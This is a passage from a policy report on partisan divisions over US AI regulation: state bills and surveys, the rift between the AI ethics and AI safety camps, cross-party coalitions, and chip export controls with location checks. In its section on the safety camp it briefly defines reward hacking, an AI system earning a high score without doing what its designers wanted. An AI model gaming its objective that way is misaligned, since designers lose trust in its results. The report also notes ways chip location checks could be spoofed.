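Republicans did not oppose both bills, though they probably would have if they were simply rejecting whatever Democrats wanted. A plausible alternative is that Republicans who dislike rules on business also dislike government surveillance. But the bills differed in their subject, their witnesses and the industries they affected, so the comparison cannot show which factor mattered most.

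Bipartisan agreement can weaken as rules become stricter, as it did in Illinois. In 2019, legislators of both parties voted to require employers to tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires. Representative Wheeler, a Republican, defended it as "dipping our toe in the water", but a small group of Republicans voted against it.

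Jacobson and colleagues call the earlier kind of agreement a "pseudo-consensus". Some Democrats may vote for a weak law, such as a notice requirement, as a step towards stronger rules, while some Republicans may vote for it to prevent them. Because their aims conflict, the next bill is harder to pass.

These conclusions are limited because the researchers studied only laws that passed, and only four of the five regulatory laws they had identified. They acknowledge that their method would miss any party hostility that stopped other bills from reaching a vote.

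### Local officials after ChatGPT

For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed elected officials in counties, towns and cities before and after ChatGPT's release. The survey organisation CivicPulse drew random samples and collected 524 complete responses in spring 2022 and 504 a year later.

Support for government regulation of AI rose from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats, narrowing the gap between the parties from 32 points to 16. But the narrowing was not statistically significant in the researchers' model, and they surveyed different people in each wave, so the evidence is stronger for the rise in support than for the convergence.

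The officials also predicted AI's effects on 17 things between 2025 and 2050, including jobs, surveillance and the risk of war. The parties differed significantly on only two, physical health and quality of life, and Republicans were slightly more pessimistic about both. But the parties differed on nearly every policy. The table shows the average gap on a five-point scale, after adjusting for age, education, type of community and other characteristics. The estimates are for 2022, and none changed significantly by 2023.

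| Federal policy in response to AI | Officials of all parties in favour (%) | Democrats' lead over Republicans (scale points) |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter data privacy | 80 | Not significant |
| Retraining for workers at risk | 76 | 0.6 |
| Rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair | 72 | 0.6 |
| Stronger antitrust rules | 58 | 0.7 |
| Stricter requirements for AI in court decisions | 55 | 0.8 |
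| Bias audits of hiring software | 52 | 0.8 |
| Universal basic income | 24 | 1.7 |

The widest gaps were on universal basic income, corporate taxes and wage subsidies, which are old disputes about taxing and spending. Subsidies for making chips and AI hardware, the item closest to compute policy, had one of the narrowest gaps, at 0.5.

Republicans and Democrats therefore seem to have feared similar things but disagreed about what government should do. Their disagreement looks more like a difference over the role of government than reactive devaluation, since no policy came with a sponsor's name. But Hatz and colleagues based their measure of party partly on answers about ideology, so they cannot separate party loyalty from conservative or liberal beliefs. Each official rated only five of the fifteen policies, so each policy received roughly 340 answers.

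These officials rarely write AI law, and 57 per cent thought their local government was unlikely to have to decide on AI policy in the next few years. The 2023 wave is evidence that Republican officials were open to regulation before Trump began his campaign against state AI laws, but no later survey appears to have repeated the questions.

### Votes in statehouses

Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, analysed more than 1,700 individual votes from 32 final-passage roll calls between 2019 and 2022. They compared the gap between the two parties on AI bills with the gap on everything else. AI votes began as less partisan than the average vote but were more partisan by 2022. With only 32 roll calls over four years, a few contentious bills could account for much of the change.

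The researchers then separated consumer-protection bills, which guarded people against misuse of AI or promoted equal opportunity, from the rest, most of which concerned economic development. On consumer-protection bills, the predicted chance of a yes vote was 99.8 per cent for a Democrat and 84 per cent for a Republican. Votes on the other bills showed no clear party pattern.

The party gap remained after the model controlled for each legislator's position on a left-right scale. This is the closest any of these studies comes to separating party from ideology. It does not prove that partisan identity explains the gap, because party leaders can put pressure on members, and Republicans and Democrats represent different kinds of district.

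Final-passage votes probably understate opposition, since leaders seldom call a vote they expect to lose. Only 27 of the 181 AI bills that states considered between 2018 and 2022 became law. Sorting bills by their summaries can also mislead. Parinandi and colleagues describe Idaho's law as a ban on algorithmic bias, although legislators had removed that requirement.

States with higher unemployment were less likely to adopt AI laws, and adoption was also less likely when inflation was high. The researchers suspect that legislators did not want to be seen promoting AI while voters worried about jobs. There was only weak evidence that states where Democrats controlled the whole government were more likely to adopt AI laws, and a legislature's average ideology made no significant difference.

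### Who sponsors AI bills, and where they fail

By June 2025, Democrats had introduced 173 of that year's 260 state AI bills, Republicans had introduced 84, and only three were bipartisan, according to *How different states are approaching AI*, a Brookings Institution analysis by Dawson, Desouza and colleagues (2025). Democrats introduced about twice as many bills as Republicans. Because Republicans hold more state legislative seats, the gap per member was wider, at roughly two and a half times. But a bill sponsored by one party can still win votes from the other, and bans on election deepfakes and on AI-generated child abuse images drew interest from both.

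Despite that shared interest, none of the 53 bills that states introduced on child abuse images and non-consensual intimate images had become law by late June, and most had died in committee. Party hostility is an unlikely reason, given the subject. Some states may have seen little urgency because they already had similar laws.

A 2026 follow-up by Denford, Dawson and colleagues, *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, examined 385 bills. It found the most activity in Democratic-leaning states with younger populations and in high-income states with Democratic governors. The researchers describe an ideological barrier in conservative states and a material barrier in poorer ones, which lack the money and staff to write technical laws. Their method identifies combinations of conditions shared by states with similar results, but it cannot show what legislators were thinking.

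*Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, examines which bills became law. Bills on responsible governance, mostly institution-building measures, did best, with 44 of 114 (38.6 per cent) passing, compared with 15.5 per cent of bills on transparency and trust. Bills also stalled in high-income, Democratic-leaning states, where the researchers suspect that technology companies slowed them down. In some states with a Democratic governor and a Republican-leaning electorate, legislators may have blocked bills to deny the governor a victory, which would be a clearer case of competition for control. The researchers offer this as a guess, and it was the weakest of their four explanations for bills that did not pass.

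The failure of bills on algorithmic discrimination suggests that not every AI bill fails for partisan reasons. Legislators introduced dozens of broad bills on the subject in 2025, several of them resembling Colorado's 2024 law, and all of them failed. Babwah Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, partly attribute the shift away from such laws to the Trump administration's opposition to diversity programmes.

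Two of the bills that got furthest were in Virginia and Connecticut. Virginia's legislature passed its bill, but the Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed it because of the burden on small firms. In Connecticut, the disagreement was within the Democratic Party. A similar bill from the Democratic legislature died in 2024 after Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, threatened a veto. The 2025 version passed the state Senate but went no further. Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* recounts both cases. Engine lobbies for startups and shares Youngkin's concern, but the events are public record.

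Researchers disagree about whether the states are moving toward agreement on AI policy. Babwah Brennen and colleagues counted 159 AI laws in 2025, saw "deepening partisanship" in technology policy and predicted a wider divide in 2026. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus*, sees an emerging consensus in the 276 AI laws that states passed from 2023 to 2025. Thirty-eight states, for example, passed laws on deepfakes.

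The sources disagree partly because they measured different things. Legislators in red and blue states can have different priorities and still pass laws on many of the same subjects. Hayden wrote for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes broad preemption and so has a reason to stress consensus. The overlap is also greatest on the least contested subjects. Only 33 of the 276 laws placed specific duties on companies that develop or deploy AI, and 12 states, a few of them Republican-led, had passed such a law.

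Reports from 2026 suggest that the divide has not stopped states from acting. In February Michigan Public's *These major issues have brought together Democrats and Republicans in states* (2026) described the parties coming together over AI and data centres. According to Fortune (2026), states were increasingly regulating AI by June, six months after Trump had warned them not to, though with narrower bills than before. These covered chatbots used by children, employers' use of AI and the prevention of catastrophes.

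### Why officials can divide where voters agree

Majorities of both Republican and Democratic voters supported all five proposals for domestic AI regulation in an August 2025 survey described in the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Congress was then considering the proposals, and voters supported them despite finding some merit in the argument that regulation could harm innovation. Officials could divide over the same proposals for several reasons.

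Legislators have to vote on specific provisions, not just the broad aims that pollsters often ask voters about. In both the 2021 survey and the Illinois votes, the parties largely shared the aim but disagreed about how to achieve it. Voters would probably divide more too if pollsters described the costs and paperwork.

Officials also hear from interest groups that voters don't, such as the insurers and civil rights groups that testified in Colorado. If a lobby persuades only one party's members, a vote can split along party lines even when no one dislikes the other side.

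Few voters rank AI among their top issues, so party leaders may have more influence over a legislator's vote on it. Trump's executive order of December 2025 gave Republican legislators a clear signal from their party's leader, along with threats to sue states and withhold federal infrastructure money. States still passed AI laws afterwards, but the order may have made the bills narrower. Nobody knows what legislators would have passed without it.

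Politicians also tend to hold more consistently liberal or conservative views than the people who elect them. Policing is one example. In public opinion research cited by Jacobson and colleagues, Democrats were more willing than Republicans to support police use of AI for controversial purposes such as predicting crime, even though they trusted the police less. Among the legislators who answered Jacobson and colleagues' own survey, Democrats were much warier than Republicans.

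That comparison mixes different questions and different years. Jacobson and the Schiffs reused many questions from an earlier survey of the public, so a direct comparison is feasible. But no study appears to have asked legislators and the voters they represent about the same AI rule, in the same words and at the same time.

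## The AI ethics and AI safety camps: how far apart, and when they work together

Legislators hear from advocates far more than voters hear from them, and the advocates who want AI regulated are also divided. If the AI ethics and AI safety camps will not back each other's proposals, a bill can lose supporters before either party takes a position on it. This divide does not follow party lines, but it could hurt bills in a similar way, because members of each camp may think less of an idea when it comes from the other.

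### What each camp believes

The safety camp grew out of the work of writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that people could lose control of an AI system much more capable than they are. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned that worry into a list of engineering problems. These include reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system whose work people cannot easily check. In May 2023 leading scientists and company heads signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

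The ethics camp focuses on harm that has already happened. Its researchers study biased hiring software, police use of facial recognition and the working conditions of people who label data. They want the people affected to have a say in how systems are designed, and the law to be clear about who is responsible for a bad automated decision. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, titled a 2023 article "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype".

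*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) sums up the difference as control versus justice. When a system does harm, a safety researcher tends to look for a badly specified goal, while an ethics researcher asks whose interests the goal served. Safety researchers also complain that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague for an engineer to act on, and ethics researchers complain that talk of catastrophe distracts from the harm AI is doing now.

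### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

The distraction argument holds that money, talent and political attention are limited, and that a disaster that could kill everyone will take priority over any ordinary injustice, even if the disaster is unlikely. People whom AI already harms, many of them from marginalised groups, therefore have to wait. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that took this view and urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a UK House of Lords committee took a milder view. It thought the apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and might distract policymakers, but it did not rule out catastrophe.

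Some critics also argue that AI companies like to discuss extinction because it makes their products sound powerful and keeps regulators away from the ones already on sale. Critics on both the left and the right suspect the companies' motives. In September 2026, Steve Bannon accused the companies asking for safety rules of using the crisis to create "a moat, a cartel", according to Scripps News' *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*.

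Safety advocates reply that concern is not a fixed quantity. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that one worry about AI usually adds to another. Someone who learns that developers cannot fully control a chatbot has more reason to doubt a hiring tool too, and a regulator needs much the same staff and legal powers to inspect either. The charge that warnings of existential risk are meant to help the industry is also hard to reconcile with how investors behave. A manifesto popular in Silicon Valley lists "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "social responsibility" together as "The Enemy".

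Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all on one subject: catastrophic risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was, and how serious it would be.

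Participants consistently thought present harms more likely than catastrophe. The headlines about catastrophe raised the belief that AI could cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how these headlines affected views of present harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of present harms | First measured | Repeated in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
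| They are likely (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| They would be serious (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they corrected for the chance that some results would look significant by luck. After the correction, only the February increase was clearly significant. The fall of 0.42 points in May, the only result that supports the distraction argument, came very close to significance but did not reappear in the larger sample a month later.

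These experiments are good evidence that frightening headlines don't make the public forget about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about money and political time, which are what many ethics researchers had in mind. Participants who rate each risk separately can raise every score at once, but a foundation with a fixed budget or a committee with a dozen hearing days can't give more to one risk without giving less to another. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on funders or legislators.

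The safety camp may need the ethics camp's issues more than the other way round. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

### How far apart the researchers are

Two studies have tried to measure the divide using published research. Roytburg and Miller looked at who writes papers with whom. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They then linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the set.

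In a co-authorship network of 4,564 authors, 83.1 per cent of the links joined two people in the same camp. With two camps of similar size, about half the links would fall inside a camp if people chose co-authors without regard to camp, so the preference is strong. But 51 per cent of the authors had published work that used both camps' keywords, so sorting them into two sides is rather artificial, and the camps are less separate than the 83.1 per cent figure suggests.

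According to the paper's abstract, 5 per cent of papers account for over 85 per cent of the connections between the camps, but the detailed results are about authors, not papers. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors sit on 88.1 per cent of the shortest routes from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent, so most of that concentration comes from the way co-authorship works, with a few prolific people connecting everyone else. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9 per cent of safety-ethics pairs of researchers could reach each other within five links, against 21.5 per cent with shuffled labels.

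*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines what researchers in each camp wrote about the other. It covers 3,555 papers, half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from safety research, including papers from 35 safety laboratories and individual researchers. A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly it addressed the other camp and one for how far it combined the two camps' ideas.

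| Type of paper | Addresses the other camp | Combines ideas | Share or number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengaged | Little | Little | 95.4 per cent |
| Coexisting | Little | Much | 72 papers |
| Bridging | Much | Much | 59 papers |
| Confrontational | Much | Little | 32 papers |

Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, and made up 26 of the 32 confrontational papers. Some argued that fears of losing control assume abilities that real systems often lack. These small counts are uncertain. When the two researchers checked the model's scores on 272 papers, their agreement with it was only moderate at first, and became substantial after they read its reasons and changed some of their own scores.

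### Why silence is not hostility

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the other camp's concerns, but their scores don't measure whether a paper's omission is deliberate. A paper counts as disengaged if it barely discusses the other camp, whatever the reason. Someone writing about how a model handles noisy data has no particular reason to mention racial bias. Neither study compared the two camps with another pair of neighbouring fields, so it is hard to say whether 95 per cent is unusual. Open confrontation, the closest thing to hostility that the study measured, appeared in under 1 per cent of papers.

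Journals can also make relations between the camps look better than they are. Reviewers tend to remove insults, and much of the quarrelling happens on social media, which neither study covered. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has spent years discussing advanced AI with left-leaning academics, says people regularly call him a useful idiot for Big Tech. The two studies are therefore much better evidence of who works together than of who would oppose the other camp's bills.

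When researchers address the other camp, they mostly accept its concerns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a second model to label each stance that the 163 papers engaging with the other camp took towards a risk or a remedy. About 71 per cent of the stances were endorsements, 26 per cent were endorsements with conditions, and only 1.4 per cent were rejections. Nobody checked the labels independently, but the margin is large enough that a fair number of errors would not change the conclusion.

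The ethics and safety camps both worry about opaque systems, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, but for different reasons. Ethics researchers want systems to be explainable so that, for example, someone refused a loan can challenge the decision, while safety researchers want to see inside them to catch dangerous behaviour. The camps come closest to conflict over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Safety researchers worry that criminals will misuse these models, while many ethics researchers worry more about a few companies controlling the technology.

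### The case for an alliance

Arnold and Toner (2024), two researchers at Georgetown University, argued in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground* that the feud between the ethics and safety camps was helping the industry. They pointed out that both camps want AI regulated and that technology companies were lobbying against both. Dozens of AI bills had stalled in Congress by August 2024. Arnold and Toner wanted the camps to start with policies that each would support for its own reasons, since unlikely allies can have outsized influence in Washington.

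They did not identify a bill that failed because of the feud, and lobbying or lack of interest could explain the stalled bills just as well. Their practical suggestion is stronger than their diagnosis, because when both camps want the same clause, both benefit from it at the same time and neither has to rely on a promise, as it might in a package deal.

The first six demands in the table are the ones Arnold and Toner list. The rest come from the research and campaigns of one camp or the other. Some people in both camps disagree with their camp's positions.

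| Demand | Ethics camp | Safety camp |
|---|---|---|
| More AI expertise in government | Yes | Yes |
| Better ways to measure risks and abilities | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audits of AI companies | Yes | Yes |
| A public record of AI incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosure of training data and test results | Yes | Yes |
| Legal liability for developers | Yes | Yes |
| Fairness audits of hiring, lending and housing | A central demand | Rarely works on it |
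| Rules on data workers and environmental damage | A central demand | Rarely works on it |
| Limits on releasing powerful open-weight models | Often wary | Often in favour |
| A ban or pause on superintelligence | Some call the danger hype | Many groups in favour |

The two camps may also agree less about audits than the table suggests. A safety group may want an auditor to check whether a model can help someone build a weapon, while a civil rights group may want one to check who gets rejected for a job. Both can sign a letter asking for independent audits, then disagree when a legislator has to define what the auditor looks for.

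### Is the left neglecting AI?

Early in 2026 the argument between the camps became one about the American left. In Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, the writer Dan Kagan-Kans accused left-wing intellectuals of dismissing AI as a fraud and so leaving the debate to the right. He quoted dismissals from The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1, and from the novelist Cory Doctorow, who called AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". He traced the idea to a 2021 paper by Bender and three colleagues, which compared language models to parrots that repeat words without understanding them. Kagan-Kans thinks researchers who expected rapid progress left universities for companies, so people who listen mainly to academics hear mostly from the doubters.

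The journalist Brian Merchant replied that the left already has the upper hand on the issue. Catherine Bracy, who runs the progressive group TechEquity in California, mostly sided with Kagan-Kans. In *The Critics are Right*, she argued that it hardly matters politically whether AI is about to match human intelligence, because it is already changing people's lives. In her view, the left talks about "algorithmic bias" and corporate power, while the right talks about children, relationships and the dignity of work, which are what voters care about. She also complained that AI safety groups "seem to save their harshest critiques for us".

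Kagan-Kans has a case about the writers and magazines he quotes. He made an exception for politicians such as Bernie Sanders, and voters seem to be another. In the October ABC poll, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of human extinction from AI, an answer that people who thought AI was a fancy autocomplete would not give.

### When they have acted together

California's Senate Bill 1047 was an early test of whether the safety camp could recruit allies on the left. The 2024 bill would have made developers of the most expensive AI models write and follow safety plans, and would have let the state sue them over severe harm. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it with Encode Justice, a youth group, and Economic Security Project Action, which campaigns against inequality.

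The sponsors' statement quoted in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* lists unions representing service workers, actors, ironworkers and food workers among the bill's supporters, along with the National Organization for Women and the Latino Community Foundation. Many of these groups had their own reasons. Actors feared for their livelihoods, and ParentsTogether Action (2024), in its letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, compared AI with social media and gun violence, where parents were "always playing catch up". Safety advocates and the left formed a coalition, but the sponsors' list named no organisation of AI ethics researchers.

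Opposition to the bill also crossed party lines. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a Trump supporter, opposed it, and the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, all California Democrats in Congress, urged a veto, arguing that the bill could stifle innovation. Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on September 29, 2024, and signed a narrower law a year later. Industry opposition and disagreement among Democrats explain the veto better than party identity does, because the legislature that passed the bill was also Democratic.

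The next large effort drew supporters from further right. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a safety group, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. The signers included Prince Harry, Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak (O'Brien, 2025). According to Gizmodo, others included the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and former members of Congress from both parties.

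The statement listed fears ranging from the loss of jobs and civil liberties to extinction, which made it easy for people with different motives to sign. It committed nobody to a particular law, and Congress did not act on it.

The same institute then brought a wider group to New Orleans to agree on principles. Bracy attended and wrote that she had never met 97 per cent of the people in the room, yet found them "remarkably aligned". On March 4, the institute published the resulting 33 principles as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

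| Part of the coalition | Some of the signers |
|---|---|
| Unions | American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the AFL-CIO's technology institute |
| Progressive groups | Public Citizen, Progressive Democrats of America |
| Conservatives | Bannon, Beck, the Institute for Family Studies |
| Religious leaders | Congress of Christian Leaders, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals |
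| Safety groups | Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, Pause AI, the Alliance for Secure AI |
| Critics of technology companies | Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy |

The Alliance for Secure AI tries to give the safety camp a voice among conservatives; its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, is a Republican strategist. Some signers had also opposed a federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025.

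The declaration is more specific than the superintelligence statement. Signers agreed on off-switches for powerful systems, independent oversight, safety tests for chatbots, labels on AI-generated content, legal liability for developers, criminal penalties for executives in the worst cases, and a permanent ban on legal personhood for AI systems. It is the broadest agreement that any members of the ethics camp have signed, but it omits the camp's best-known demand. The words "bias" and "discrimination" do not appear in its 33 principles, and "race" appears only in the sense of a competition. The principles also leave out compute monitoring and China.

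The signers first met in public on September 15, at the institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Sanders and Bannon spoke back to back, and the other speakers included Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn, Republican Representative Chip Roy, Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal and Randi Weingarten, the president of the teachers' union. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, noted that the speakers broadly wanted stronger safeguards but did not agree on what these should be. Sanders and Bannon disagreed about China and about which branch of government should act. Sanders announced a bill, while Bannon wanted Trump to act alone: "This is not legislation; this has to be executive action."

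Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the bill eight days later. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and allow prison sentences of up to 20 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. But Bannon and the other conservatives had signed up to a ban that could end once scientists and the public were satisfied, not a permanent one. The sponsors also tied a demand with signers in both parties to the Democrats, since they wanted the bill to be a top priority for the party if it won Congress, as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported.

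### Does working with the left cost support on the right?

Safety advocates have reason to worry that Republican voters could come to see safety rules as a project of Sanders, the unions and the Democratic leadership. The other party's backing lowered support in Ma and Miles's trade experiment, so some Republican voters who now favour safety rules might then turn against them.

So far, though, the safety camp's ties to unions and civil rights groups do not seem to be why some leading Republicans reject a slowdown. Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States, and Trump made the same point about winning the race, according to NHPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). Trump was responding to a call from the heads of AI companies, and he attacked Anthropic's Dario Amodei by name. The safety camp's ties also did not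 stop Blackburn and Roy from speaking at an event with a union president, or the Institute for Family Studies from signing the same text as Progressive Democrats of America.

How much conservative support the safety camp would lose by working with the ethics camp probably depends on which of the left's causes it adopts. Conservatives already worry about children, work and the power of technology companies, so joint campaigns on those subjects would require little compromise from them. Disparate impact is more divisive because the parties disagree about whether unequal results are wrong in themselves. Idaho's court-software bill passed unanimously only without its clause on bias. A safety group that added fairness audits to its platform would enter that dispute and could lose Republicans who would otherwise vote for an incident-reporting rule. If safety groups leave the audits out, the ethics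 camp supports the coalition without getting help with its central demand.

Alliances with the right also draw criticism from the left. The World Socialist Web Site accused Sanders and union leaders of joining hands with "the fascist right" in the headline of *The "Pro-Human Assembly" on AI* (2026). Sanders's spokesperson said that he and Bannon were not coordinating and did not wish to appear together, according to Il Foglio's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon join forces against the "tech oligarchs"* (2026). The two men want many of the same limits on AI companies, but appearing with Bannon was still a political risk for Sanders.

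## Compute monitoring: export controls and location checks on AI chips

The Pro-Human declaration leaves compute monitoring out of its principles, but Republicans and Democrats in Congress have repeatedly voted for it together. On December 3, 2026, the last committee chairman with a say agreed to put three bills on AI chips into the annual defence bill. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had kept a related measure out.

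### Four ways to monitor compute

An export licence is a government's permission to ship a controlled product abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department decides which chips need one. The seller names the buyer and the destination, and officials approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. But a licence only records where a chip is supposed to go, and a buyer in Singapore can later move it to Shanghai. Location checks can catch this, because the chip's responses to the check show roughly where it is.

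A chip can also stay in Malaysia while engineers in China use it over the internet. Cloud providers can look for this by checking who is renting, where that company has its headquarters and how much computing power it uses. At the start of 2026 the Commerce Department did not treat cloud services as exports, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), so its licensing rules did not cover the rental itself.

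Finally, a developer can report its own large training runs to the government, as Biden's 2023 order required.

| Method | What officials learn | Who has to act | Whose conduct the rule targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | Who is buying which chips | Chipmakers and exporters | Foreign buyers, mainly Chinese |
| Location check | Whether a chip is where its licence allows | Chipmakers and overseas data centres | Smugglers and their customers |
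| Customer check | Who is renting computing power | Cloud providers | Foreign users, mainly Chinese |
| Training-run report | Who is building very large models | AI developers | American developers |

Rules aimed at foreigners can still be expensive for American companies. Some analysts thought Nvidia could make up to $30 billion in a year from the sales to China that the Trump administration was planning, according to MS NOW's *Bucking Trump, House committee OKs bill to check sales of AI chips*. So if Republicans accept export controls but reject domestic reporting, sparing business cannot be their only reason.

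### Locating a chip by signal delay

No signal travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer a message limits how far away it can be. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it to prove its identity, then sends it back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 200*t* kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 100*t* kilometres away.

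Suppose a licence allows a chip to be in Singapore. If a server there sends the chip a message and gets a reply in 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. A chip can seem farther away by delaying its reply, but it cannot seem nearer, because it cannot reply before the message arrives.

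A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is near the server, but a slow reply doesn't show that it is far away. A chip that really is in Singapore might take 25 milliseconds to answer over a congested network, so the server has to send many requests and keep the fastest reply. A smuggler who copied the chip's secret key could also have another machine near the server answer in its place.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of location checks on AI chips at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not two warehouses in the same city.

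Nvidia already has a location-checking tool, Fleet Intelligence, which combines signal delay with data from the servers that hold the chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The customer installs an open-source program that sends this data to Nvidia, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains, and Nvidia's two newest generations of chips can also prove cryptographically that they are genuine. A customer who controls a server can presumably switch the program off, so inspectors would have to treat missing data as a warning sign and visit the site.

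### From the GAIN AI Act to the 2026 defence bill

Four Republicans and four Democrats, led by Bill Huizenga (R-Michigan) and Bill Foster (D-Illinois), introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in the House in May 2025. The text released by Huizenga's office gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on exported AI chips. By August, a version Huizenga filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) allowed a year.

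The first measure to come close to becoming law was the GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Republican senator Jim Banks of Indiana. It would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced AI chips to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The Senate passed it as part of its 2025 defence bill, but House and Senate negotiators left it out of the final text they released on December 7 (Mondaq, 2025).

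Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg wrote in December 2026 that Nvidia had led the lobbying against the act with White House backing. At a hearing that month, Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to stop it. In the month the act disappeared, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the US government.

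On January 12, 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, sponsored by New York Republican Mike Lawler, by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let the Commerce Department require licences for using controlled chips over a network when it judges that such use could seriously threaten national security. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but did not get a vote in the Senate, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026).

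All 202 Democrats who voted supported the bill, as did 167 of the 189 Republicans, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of January 12, 2026* (2026). Nobody spoke against it on the floor, so the debate does not show why the other 22 Republicans opposed it.

Reactive devaluation would predict some lost Democratic votes for the bill, because a Republican sponsored it and it would give new powers to Trump's Commerce Department. Gabe Amo of Rhode Island, who spoke for the Democrats, accused Trump of loosening export controls to enrich "himself and his billionaire friends", but still urged members to vote yes (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

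Nine days later the House Foreign Affairs Committee considered the AI OVERWATCH Act, sponsored by its Republican chairman, Brian Mast of Florida. The bill set two thresholds for a chip's computing power. Exporters would need a licence that Congress could block to sell chips above the first, and sales of chips above the second to countries such as China would be illegal.

Sacks, the White House adviser, attacked the bill on social media and shared a post alleging that "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff were behind it. This hostile party cue to Republicans largely failed. The committee approved the bill 42 to 2, with one member voting present, and all three who declined to support it were Republicans, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Mast gave Republicans a favourable cue by presenting the bill as an extension of Trump's existing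 limits, and he drew on technical advice from the administration.

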